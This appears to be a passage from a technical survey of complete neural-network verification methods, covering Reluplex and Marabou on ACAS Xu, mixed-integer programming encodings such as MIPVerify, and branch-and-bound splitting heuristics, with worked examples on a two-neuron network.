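The 45 ACAS Xu networks were a prototype replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for the certified computers on board an aircraft. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It has six hidden layers and five inputs, which are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

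Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties and ran Reluplex on them. These are seven of them:

| Property | Networks | Verdict | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | holds for 41, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | violated for 35, holds for 1 | 23 hours |
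| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

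The other three properties each concerned a single network and held, after 5 to 28 hours.

All the networks have the same size, yet the third property took about 11 minutes per network and the fifth took 50 hours. The third property's input region covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles, while the fifth's covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet. The property that timed out allows any direction and every distance up to 60,760 feet.

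Reluplex examined only a tiny part of the 2^300 possible activation patterns. For the first property, it made about 1.5 million splits over all the networks. It never had to fix close to 300 neurons in a row, and the deepest chain averaged 47 splits.

Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 violations of the second property were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option if the previous advice was a turn. The property was therefore too strict. The only other violation, of the last property in the table, was a real fault. The network's advice differed from the lookup table's, as simulations had already suggested, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

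The Reluplex paper also reports local robustness tests for five inputs of one network. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. For another, Reluplex found a counterexample at 0.05 in 24 seconds and took ten minutes to prove robustness at 0.025. Reluplex could check global robustness only for small networks, because the check compares two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs, which doubles the number of ReLUs and no longer restricts the inputs to a small region. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle make an answer wrong.

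### Marabou

Marabou (2019) reimplements Reluplex with its own simplex engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the solver changed over the following five years.

Fixing a neuron on used to mean adding the equation a = z, and the solver had to recompute its tableau for every new equation. Marabou 2.0 instead introduces a variable c = a − z for every ReLU at the start. Since c can never be negative, the solver can fix a neuron on by requiring c ≤ 0, and off by requiring a ≤ 0. A split then only changes a bound, and the solver undoes the split by restoring the old bound. This cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half, and the solver no longer has to save the whole tableau at every split.

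Marabou 2.0 also makes more use of the network's structure. Reluplex represents a network as a collection of equations and ReLU pairs. Marabou 2.0 works out the layers from the constraints, propagates bounds through them at each new point in the search, and passes the tighter bounds to the solver.

The third big change replaces Reluplex's repairs. As the run above showed, they can go round in circles until a split ends the cycle. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, attribute this to the way Reluplex fixes ReLUs one by one and may violate the linear constraints when it does so. Their method, DeepSoI, never leaves the triangle relaxation, and it measures how far all the ReLUs together are from their correct values. The error of one ReLU is

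E = min(a − z, a).

The first term is the error if the neuron is on, and the second is the error if it is off. Neither term can be negative inside the triangle, and E is zero exactly when a = ReLU(z). The sum of infeasibilities is the total of E over all ReLUs. Any point in the relaxation of a query where this sum is zero is a real counterexample.

Minimising this sum directly is hard because of the "min" in every term. But once the solver chooses one of the two terms for each neuron, the sum is linear and a linear program can minimise it. For the query y ≥ 2.5 on the two-neuron network, the four choices have these minima:

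| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Function to minimise | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | y − 2·x1 | 0.5 |
| on | off | y − z1 | 0.5 |
| off | on | y − z2 | 0.5 |
| off | off | y | 2.5 |

None is zero, so there is no counterexample. The minimum, 0.5, is the gap that Reluplex kept moving between the two neurons.

A network with hundreds of neurons has too many possible choices of terms to try them all, so DeepSoI searches at random. It minimises the sum for one choice, proposes switching one neuron's term, and accepts or rejects the switch with a probability designed to favour low sums without trapping the search in a local minimum. If the sum reaches zero, DeepSoI has found a counterexample. If it reaches its search limit first, the solver splits on the neuron that seems to affect the sum most and searches again in each half. The random search therefore mainly helps find counterexamples and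 choose good splits, while proofs still come from splitting and tighter bounds.

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues report that DeepSoI made Marabou significantly faster and that the improved solver outperformed the other complete verifiers they tested. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263, with one processor core and an hour per query. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These figures cover all the changes in Marabou 2.0 together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from DeepSoI.

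Marabou can also divide a query among several cores and write out proofs of its "unsat" answers. It accepts almost any combination of linear constraints and common activation functions, so researchers have used it on problems far from image robustness. One study used it to check Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, for whether users can get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that they cannot for most of the job profiles examined, and found a way for some. In another project, researchers looked for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. They chained copies of the navigation network, one for each time step, and checked whether the last state could equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and some of these loops also occurred on the real robot.

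### Learning from contradictions

When a solver reaches a contradiction, it can undo its last split. Reluplex can undo several splits at once. In an example from Katz and colleagues, Reluplex has made eight nested splits when it finds a contradiction caused by the fifth, so it undoes the eighth, seventh and sixth together. However, it can still reach the same contradiction again in another part of the search.

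SAT solvers avoid this by conflict-driven clause learning, which stores the cause of each contradiction as a new rule. For a neural network, such a rule concerns the states of neurons. Suppose a solver has fixed 40 neurons out of 300 and finds a contradiction that depends on only three of them: neuron 5 on, neuron 17 off and neuron 200 on. It then learns the clause

neuron 5 is off, or neuron 17 is on, or neuron 200 is off.

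This single clause rules out an eighth of all 2^300 patterns. It holds for the whole query, whatever order the solver fixes the neurons in. If two of the three neurons are already in the forbidden states, the solver can set the third without splitting on it.

The solver needs three clauses for the two-neuron network. If neuron 1 is off, y can't reach 2.5, so the solver adds the clause "neuron 1 is on". The same argument gives "neuron 2 is on". With both on, y is at most 2, which gives the third clause, "neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is off". No on/off pattern satisfies all three clauses, so the property holds.

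Short clauses are more useful because each additional neuron in a clause halves the number of patterns it excludes, but it is hard to tell which neurons caused a contradiction. Ehlers's Planet lets every fixed neuron violate its constraint and uses a linear program to minimize the weighted sum of the violations. It then enforces the constraint of the neuron with the largest violation and solves the program again, repeating this until no solution remains. The neurons whose constraints were enforced are enough to explain the contradiction. Ehlers found that this made the clauses much shorter. But Planet still learned long clauses on the digit query it couldn't finish in four hours, so the method may rule out few patterns at a time on hard queries.

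Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built their verifier NeuralSAT around clause learning. A SAT solver chooses neuron states, a theory solver looks for contradictions in an over-approximation of the network, and each contradiction becomes a clause. NeuralSAT also restarts its search periodically, so it can begin with different neurons, while the learned clauses keep it from retrying combinations of neuron states it has already ruled out. Duong and colleagues present the combination of clause learning with such a theory solver as new, although Planet had already learned clauses from a linear relaxation in 2017. They report clear benefits on a set of difficult benchmarks.

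Wu and colleagues were still adding full clause learning to Marabou 2.0 when they described the solver in 2024. They had already rebuilt how it saves and restores its state, partly to make this possible.

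## Mixed-integer programming encodings

Reluplex and Marabou are solvers written for neural networks. The alternative is to translate the query into a problem that existing optimisation software can handle, such as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial MILP solvers include Gurobi and CPLEX. A whole-number variable can represent whether a ReLU is on or off, and the rest of the ReLU's behaviour can be written as linear constraints.

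### One binary variable per neuron

Take an unstable neuron with value z before the ReLU and a after it, and pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u. Introduce a variable d that can only be 0 or 1, and require

a ≥ z,  a ≥ 0,  a ≤ z − l(1 − d),  a ≤ u·d.

If d = 1, the first and third constraints force a = z, and a ≥ 0 means that z can't be negative, so the neuron is on. If d = 0, the second and fourth force a = 0, and a ≥ z means that z can't be positive, so the neuron is off. In each case the remaining constraints exclude nothing, because z always lies between l and u. Stable neurons don't need d. This is usually called the big-M encoding, after versions that use one large constant M in place of −l and u.

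In the two-neuron network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the program is to maximise y = a1 + a2 subject to

a1 ≥ x1 + x2,  a1 ≥ 0,  a1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − d1),  a1 ≤ 2·d1,
a2 ≥ x1 − x2,  a2 ≥ 0,  a2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − d2),  a2 ≤ 2·d2,

with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. The maximum is 2, the true one.

Now let d1 and d2 take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits on a1 gives 2·a1 ≤ z1 + 2, or a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1, which is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The same holds for a2. The maximum rises to 3, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with d1 = d2 = 0.75. This works for any l and u. Dropping the whole-number requirement gives exactly Ehlers's relaxation, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

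### What the solver does with it

A MILP solver starts from that relaxation and can stop if the relaxed bound proves the property. Otherwise it picks a variable with a fractional value, creates one subproblem with that variable at 0 and another with it at 1, and solves the relaxation of each. For the property y ≤ 2.5 the search looks like this:

| Subproblem | Relaxed bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
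| nothing fixed | 3 | split on d1 |
| d1 = 0 | 2 | finished |
| d1 = 1 | 3 | split on d2 |
| d1 = 1, d2 = 0 | 2 | finished |
| d1 = 1, d2 = 1 | 2 | finished |

The search solves five linear programs in total, one more than checking all four activation patterns directly. It saves work only on larger networks. With d1 = 0, the bound let the solver finish that branch without deciding neuron 2, and in a large network one such bound can let it skip decisions on hundreds of neurons.

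Solvers also add cuts, which are inequalities that every whole-number solution satisfies but the current fractional solution doesn't. The joint inequality from the first section, y ≤ 1 + x1, would be one, since the fractional solution has y = 3 at x1 = 1. With this cut, the first linear program would give 2 and the solver wouldn't need to split. But a general solver derives cuts from the constraints without using the fact that they describe a network, so it may well miss this one.

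Verification time depends heavily on the solver. On one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, compared with 19 and 36 seconds with the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK. GLPK also timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### Why the bounds decide the solving time

The encoding is correct for any l and u that enclose the neuron's actual values. Using −10,000 and 10,000 everywhere would avoid computing bounds, but it would make the relaxation much looser. In the example, the relaxed bound on y would be 10,001, and fixing neuron 1 off would only lower it to 5,001, so the solver could never finish a subproblem before fixing both neurons. On a network with hundreds of neurons, the search would check nearly every pattern. Large constants also make rounding errors more dangerous. Constants that are too small make the answer wrong. With l = −0.5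 and u = 0.5, the solver would report that y never exceeds 1.

So the verifier has to compute good bounds before the real search starts. There are three usual methods, and they differ from the second layer onwards. (In the first layer, interval arithmetic is already exact if the inputs vary independently.) Suppose the example had another neuron with z3 = y − 2.5:

| Method | Upper bound on z3 | What it shows about the neuron |
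|---|---|---|
| interval arithmetic | 1.5 | unstable |
| LP, with the triangle relaxation | 0.5 | unstable |
| MILP, with every earlier neuron exact | −0.5 | always off |

Interval arithmetic takes about as long as running the network. The LP method solves up to two linear programs per neuron, each covering all the layers before that neuron. The MILP method finds the best possible bounds, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons in the earlier layers. Computing bounds is only worthwhile if it saves more time in the search than it takes.

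The MILP method is faster if each MILP covers only the preceding layer or two. Stopping the solver early also saves time, and the bounds are still correct provided the verifier uses the solver's proven upper limit on the maximum and not the best solution found so far. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) held that these small MILPs give correct bounds only if the solver finishes. Tjeng and colleagues objected that the solver has a proven limit at every moment, which shrinks as the search proceeds, so one can stop at any time and use the current limit.

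### Four encodings from 2017

Four groups published MILP encodings in the year Reluplex appeared. Cheng and colleagues used a separate M for each neuron and computed it with interval arithmetic or with small MILPs over the two preceding layers. They also set CPLEX to split on neurons in early layers first, since those influence all the later ones. They tested 20 queries, each about one image of a digit, on networks with 100 or 200 hidden neurons and with a limit of one hour. CPLEX solved 12 queries with M = 10,000 everywhere, 13 with interval bounds, and 18 with the MILP bounds and the splitting order. But all seven queries that had taken less than 15 seconds with M = 10,000 became slower, and one went from half a second to more than five minutes.

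Cheng and colleagues' real goal was to compute a network's resilience, which was harder. They defined resilience as the smallest total change to any confidently classified input that makes at least two other classes score as high as the original one. This definition covers all such inputs rather than the neighbourhood of one image. They computed resilience only for networks with up to 70 hidden neurons, and one case took 37 minutes with 360 parallel threads.

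Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used a single "sufficiently large" M for the whole network and solved the resulting programs with Gurobi. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, Gurobi found in under a second a state in which the controller pushes the cart the wrong way. Their largest program had 526 binary variables and took 40 seconds. It came from a news classifier with all but 50 inputs fixed, and they already knew that a solution existed. A program for a two-link robot arm controller had only 192 binary variables but took 47 seconds.

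Lomuscio and Maganti concluded that Katz and colleagues had used Gurobi inefficiently in their comparison with Reluplex. They may be right, but the two groups tested different networks, and a solver's performance in finding a solution known to exist is weak evidence of its performance in proving that none exists.

*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) presents Sherlock, a tool that computes the range of a network's output while calling the MILP solver as rarely as it can. To find the maximum, Sherlock starts from a random input and follows the gradient until the output stops rising. It then uses the MILP solver to check whether any input gives an output at least δ higher. If one does, Sherlock climbs again from that input. If not, it has found the maximum to within δ.

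In the two-neuron network with δ = 0.1, a climb from (0.5, 0.2) ends at an output of 2. The solver finds no input that gives an output of 2.1 or more, so 2.1 is a proven upper bound. A climb from (−0.5, 0) would not move, because both neurons are off there and the gradient is zero, so the solver would have to supply a better starting point. Dutta and colleagues report that Sherlock scaled consistently to sparse random networks with 250 neurons and dense ones with 100, and they applied it to some networks with up to 1,500 neurons.

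The last of the four is *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017). According to Tjeng and colleagues, only this encoding used separate values for l and u, as in the constraints above, while the other three used the same M in both directions.

### MIPVerify

MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, combines separate bounds l and u with two other ideas. The first is progressive bound tightening. MIPVerify bounds every neuron with interval arithmetic and uses linear programs only if those bounds leave the neuron unstable. It stops once a neuron is provably on or off, because tighter bounds would not improve the encoding. The second idea is to compute bounds only for inputs in the ε-box around the image being verified. Bounds that hold for all possible images could be reused for every query, but they are much looser.

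To measure what each idea contributes, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. The test was local robustness at ε = 0.1 for a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. The times are averages per image, in seconds:

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete MIPVerify | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| linear programs from the start | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
| bounds for all possible images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
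| same M in both directions | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 |

The third row excludes an hour of computation shared by all the images. Reusing bounds therefore saves two seconds per image but adds 56.

The last effect is surprisingly large for what looks like a minor change. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 5, the relaxation at z = 0 allows outputs up to about 0.1 with the correct l, but up to 2.5 with M = 5 in both directions. This slack carries into every later layer and loosens its bounds.

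None of the four earlier groups had published code, so these figures don't show directly how fast their tools were. Tjeng and colleagues estimate from the figures that MIPVerify is at least ten times as fast as Fischetti and Jo's encoding and several orders of magnitude faster than the others. They also found it 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a small digit classifier choose a given wrong class. They took Reluplex's times from another group's paper, so part of the difference may come from running the tools on different computers.

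MIPVerify was fast enough to measure the robustness of several digit classifiers exactly over a whole test set, and to handle a network with 107,496 ReLUs. That was far larger than anything a complete verifier had managed before, but the number needs some context:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Wrong classes ruled out early (of 9) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
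| digits, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| digits, another certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 |

Verifying the largest network took a twentieth as long as verifying the smallest. Under 2% of its neurons were unstable, and the bounds alone ruled out most wrong classes. It was also a poor classifier, with 27% accuracy, because it had been trained for robustness at ε = 8/255.

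On the network with 500 ReLUs, MIPVerify timed out on 16% of the images, even with a limit of 20 minutes per image. An incomplete verifier designed together with that network's training method had proved 372 of those images robust. Many of the network's weights were close to zero. When Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero, timeouts fell to 3% and the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

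### Stronger formulations

The triangle is the tightest relaxation of a ReLU as a function of z. But z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, and the same z can come from many combinations of them. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, use the inputs individually. Suppose a neuron computes z = Σ w_i x_i + b, where all the weights are positive and each x_i lies between L_i and U_i. Then for every subset I of the inputs,

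a ≤ Σ (i in I) w_i (x_i − L_i(1 − d)) + (b + Σ (i not in I) w_i U_i)·d.

For a negative weight, L_i and U_i swap places. If I contains every input, this is the big-M constraint with l, and if I is empty, it is the one with u. The subsets in between are new. For the first neuron of the example they give a1 ≤ 1 + x1 and a1 ≤ 1 + x2, and for the second a2 ≤ 1 + x1 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives

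y ≤ 2,

which is the exact maximum. One linear program now proves the property, with no splitting and without relaxing the two neurons jointly.

A neuron with 784 inputs has 2^784 such inequalities, too many to write down, so the solver adds one as a cut only when the current solution violates it. One comparison per input finds the subset I that gives the largest violation. Input i belongs in I if w_i(x_i − L_i(1 − d)) is smaller than w_i·U_i·d. At the fractional solution x1 = 1, x2 = 0, d1 = 0.75, these two values for the first neuron are 1.25 and 0.75 for x1, and 0.25 and 0.75 for x2. So I contains only x2, and the cut is a1 ≤ 1 + x2, which the current value a1 = 1.5 violates.

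Anderson and colleagues report that their formulation makes solving faster. It is somewhat weaker in later layers because its inequalities assume that each neuron's inputs vary independently, which isn't true when those inputs are outputs of earlier neurons.

Venus, a verifier that Botoeva and colleagues published in 2020, instead looks for neurons whose states depend on each other. For example, ReluSplitter creates pairs of neurons p and q that are never both on. In a MILP this becomes the constraint d_p + d_q ≤ 1, which removes one of the pair's four combinations from the search. The constraint applies in every subproblem, so a network with many dependent pairs can have a much smaller search tree.

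### Where MILP is still in use

In 2026 MILP is still used as one component of larger verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which won that year's competition, uses a MILP encoding for smaller networks, as its developers explain in the report by Ladner and colleagues. The method is essentially MIPVerify's, but it computes l and u by fast bound propagation, an option that Tjeng and colleagues had already suggested. For larger networks α,β-CROWN relies on branch-and-bound with bounds computed on GPUs, where it has also adopted the idea of cuts from MILP. Three of the thirteen tools in the competition list a Gurobi licence. The licence is optional for one of them, and α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks.

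The winning team's choice is strong practical evidence that MILP is useful for small networks, although it isn't a controlled comparison. The linear programs for small networks can be solved quickly, and a general solver's cuts and search strategies can make up for the time each one takes. Larger networks require a larger linear program for every subproblem and usually have more binary variables to split on.

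The number of binary variables in a MILP encoding depends on the query, because each unstable neuron needs one. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* counts the unstable neurons when two slightly different inputs pass through copies of the same digit classifier, with 2,068 ReLUs in total. On average, 17 neurons were unstable when an eighth of the pixels were free to change, 83 when half were, and 406 when all were.

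## Branch-and-bound and the choice of what to split

The MILP search in the previous section is an example of branch-and-bound, the scheme behind most of today's leading complete verifiers. It needs a method for computing bounds, which can be an incomplete verifier, and a way to split a query in two. For the property y ≤ 2.5 it runs as follows:

```
open = [the whole query]
while open is not empty:
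    remove a subproblem S from open
    compute an upper bound on y over S
    if the bound is at most 2.5:
        discard S
    else:
        run the network on the input where the relaxed y is largest
        if the real output is above 2.5:
            stop and report "violated" with this input
        split S into two parts and add both to open
stop and report "holds"
```

A "holds" answer is sound because the two parts always cover S, and the verifier discards a part only when its bound proves the property there.

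The same scheme can compute the exact maximum of y. The verifier then keeps the largest value of y it has found at an actual input, discards every subproblem whose bound is below that value, and stops when the largest remaining bound is within a small tolerance of that value.

### One scheme for several solvers

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch-and-bound, although their SMT origins make them look quite different from a MILP solver. A branch-and-bound verifier needs a way to bound a subproblem, a way to split it, and a rule for which subproblem to take next.

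| | Relaxation of an unstable ReLU | Neuron to split | Next subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ u | one that needed too many repairs | no priority |
| Planet | triangle | no priority | no priority |
| MILP solver | triangle, plus cuts | one with a fractional on/off variable | the solver's own rules |

Reluplex's relaxation lacks the slanted upper line of the triangle, so on the two-neuron network it starts with the bound y ≤ 4, where the triangle gives y ≤ 3. But Reluplex's repairs can find a counterexample early, while Planet returns one only after it has fixed the phase of every neuron. Both solvers also learn from contradictions, a step the pseudocode above omits.

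Once the solvers were in the same form, Bunel and colleagues could combine parts of different ones. They ran what they describe as the first experimental comparison of these verifiers, and their best new combinations were almost a hundred times as fast as the previous state of the art. In a longer study, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Lu and colleagues added convolutional networks and a new rule for choosing neurons. They claim the hundredfold speed-up only "in some cases" in that study.

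The longer study varied ε to make the queries harder and kept the networks fairly small, because on large networks solving the linear programs takes so long that it hides the effect of good or bad splits. *Fast and Complete* and later verifiers addressed that bottleneck by computing bounds in parallel on GPUs.

### Splitting neurons or inputs

A verifier can split a query by fixing a neuron on or off, or by halving the range of an input. Here are both for the two-neuron network. The neuron splits are those of the MILP search in the previous section, and the input splits use the triangle relaxation with new pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic:

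| Neuron splits | Bound on y | Input splits | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | none | 3 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | x1 ≤ 0 | 1.33 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | x1 ≥ 0 | 2.67 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 |

Either way, the search ends with three subproblems instead of four activation patterns, though the input splits prove the property only by a narrow margin. The order of the splits also matters. If the verifier halves x2 first, both halves have a bound of 2.67 and need another split, so the search computes seven bounds instead of five.

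Splitting on neurons always leads to a verdict. Suppose U neurons are unstable at the start. Each split fixes one of them, so after U splits no relaxed neuron remains, and a single linear program settles the subproblem, as in the pattern-by-pattern method of the first section. No subproblem is therefore more than U splits deep, and the search ends after at most 2^(U+1) − 1 subproblems.

The proof assumes that the bounding method uses constraints such as z1 ≥ 0. A faster method that ignores them may leave a gap even when every neuron is fixed, and the verifier then has to finish with a linear program.

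Halving inputs has no such guarantee. For example, the property y ≤ 2 holds with no margin. On the square of side h in the corner at (1, 1), z2 ranges from −h to h, so the second neuron is unstable and the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 2 + h/2. The bound stays above 2 however often the verifier halves the square, so the search never ends. Neuron splits prove the same property with the five bounds in the table. Exact ties like this should be rare in practice, and a small tolerance removes them.

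The choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons usually depends on the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, so halving every input range once gives 32 boxes. Each box is half as wide in every direction, which can tighten the bounds of all 300 neurons and make many of them stable at once. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving every range once would give 2^784 boxes. Halving a single pixel's range achieves almost nothing. If a first-layer neuron weights all pixels equally, for example, its range shrinks by less than 0.1%. Li and colleagues therefore regard neuron splits as necessary for images, and input splits as effective for low-dimensional problems such as ACAS Xu. Input splits also work for smooth activation functions, which have no on and off states.

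### Which neuron to split

Splitting on a badly chosen neuron can leave the verifier with two subproblems, each as hard as the one it started with, because the bound improves in neither half. But trying out every unstable neuron before each split would take too long for most searches.

The rule that Bunel and colleagues introduced in the longer study, known as BaBSR, uses a quick estimate. A relaxed bound contains a constant for each unstable neuron, which is the price of relaxing it. In the example,

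y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1),

so each neuron adds 1. BaBSR estimates how much the constants would change if a neuron were fixed, and chooses the neuron with the largest change. The numbers it needs are left over from computing the bound, so the estimate takes hardly any time. It can be wrong, though. Fixing neuron 1 on removes its constant but also changes z1/2 to z1, and the table above shows that the bound stays at 3.

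Filtered smart branching, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2021, uses BaBSR only to shortlist candidate splits. It then computes the bounds of both halves for each candidate and picks the best. This requires two extra bound computations per candidate before every split, but the choice is based on actual bounds.

Li and colleagues look instead at the spurious counterexample that the relaxation produces. Their score for a neuron is

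(the neuron's influence on the bound) × (the height of the relaxation's upper line above the ReLU at that input).

They give the example of two equally influential neurons, one with a range of −2 to 18 and the other with −4 to 4. If the first neuron's value at the spurious counterexample is 8 and the second's is 0, their upper lines are too high by 1 and 2 respectively, so the second is the better choice despite its narrower range. The example is a good argument against choosing by width, but a weaker one against BaBSR, which would also prefer the second neuron if the biases are zero, because the constants are 1.8 for the first neuron and 2 for the second.

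The score ignores errors on the lower side of the ReLU. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues built on, can adjust the slope of the lower line without splitting, whereas only a split can improve the upper line. When they included both errors in the score, the search trees became much larger. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average rose from 578 branches to 43,855.

They compared the three rules inside α,β-CROWN. These are averages per query:

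| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | Filtered smart branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 8 branches, 7.1 s | 6 branches, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 branches, 25.2 s | 52,884 branches, 30.9 s | 19,768 branches, 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 branches, 40.7 s | 48,757 branches, 29.4 s | 34,936 branches, 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 branches, 8.5 s | 996 branches, 9.6 s | 651 branches, 8.4 s |

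Filtered smart branching built the smallest trees on all four networks and was the fastest on three. The counterexample-guided rule beat BaBSR on two of the networks and lost to it on the others. These results are averages dominated by a few very hard queries, and the median query needed at most 52 branches under any rule. On the Wide network, the counterexample-guided rule took no longer than BaBSR on 93% of the queries but still had a worse average. It looks like a good default for easy queries, but it sometimes performs very badly on hard ones.

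Lookahead branching instead spends more time on each decision. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try each candidate split, then a second split in each half, and score the result. Looking two splits deep takes six bound computations per candidate instead of two. They do this only for roughly the first five levels or rounds of the search, where a bad choice affects everything below it, and then return to a faster rule.

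Their score in Marabou counts how many other neurons become stable. If a split stabilises p neurons in one half and q in the other, the score is

p·q / (p + q + 1).

A split that stabilises five neurons in each half scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8. The score favours balanced splits because a split that leaves one half nearly as hard as before gains little.

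Trial splits can also prove facts that help the rest of the search. If neuron 7 is on in both halves of a trial split on neuron 3, it is on in the whole subproblem, and the verifier never has to split on it. Davis and colleagues use this inference only in Marabou. They consider it unsound with α,β-CROWN's bounds, which can loosen after a split, although it seems to require only correct bounds in both halves.

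Adding lookahead to BaBSR in Marabou raised the number of solved queries on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. The gain depended on the settings, and several others solved only 36. On 2,000 MNIST queries, the same combination solved 1,101 instead of 1,082. One hard query took 66 seconds instead of 538, but one easy query took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead's gains over filtered smart branching were smaller but more even. Among queries that needed branch-and-bound, it proved 413 properties instead of 411 and was 15 to 24% faster on average, depending on the network. So most of the benefit of trying out splits seems to come from the first level.

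In 2019, Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to choose which neurons to split. Davis and colleagues left learned rules out of their comparison because such rules need training in advance and usually suit only queries similar to the training data. They suggest that a learned rule could still produce the shortlist of neurons for lookahead.

### Which subproblem to take next

If the property holds, the verifier has to prove every part of the query, so the order in which it processes subproblems does not affect the size of the tree, as long as the choice of split depends only on the subproblem. Order matters when the property is violated, because the search can stop at the first counterexample. Verifiers commonly take the subproblem with the worst bound first. Depth-first search needs less memory, but it can spend a long time in a part of the tree that contains no counterexample.

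Some newer verifiers direct the search towards likely violations. One of them is Oliva, published by Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues in 2025, and Fukuda and colleagues published another method for exploring the tree adaptively in the same year. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, compared Oliva with α,β-CROWN and their own tool BMiner on 500 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

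| Verifier | Proven | Violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
| BMiner, gradient version | 373 | 12 | 385 |

Oliva found six times as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but 80 fewer proofs. The tests ran on eight processor cores without a GPU, so they don't show α,β-CROWN at its usual speed. Running an attack before the search, as Davis and colleagues did in their own α,β-CROWN runs, may also find many of the same counterexamples.

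BMiner computes fewer bounds as the verifier moves down a path. Normally the verifier computes one after every split, although most only confirm that it has to keep splitting. The bound usually improves steadily along a path, so BMiner's gradient version extrapolates to estimate how many splits a proof will need. If the bound is 1.0 above the limit at the start and 0.6 above it after four splits, the property should be provable after about ten. BMiner therefore fixes several neurons at once, checks the subproblem at depth ten, and corrects its estimate from there. It returns the branches it passed to the list of open subproblems.

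This took 17 to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network, and nearly 17% more time in the worst case. A binary tree with n final subproblems has n − 1 others above them, and the verifier can skip only those. With the same splits, even perfect predictions could therefore save only about half the bound computations. Ren and colleagues found that the savings come mainly from long paths, so a query with a shallow tree gains little.

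### Queries about two inputs or two networks

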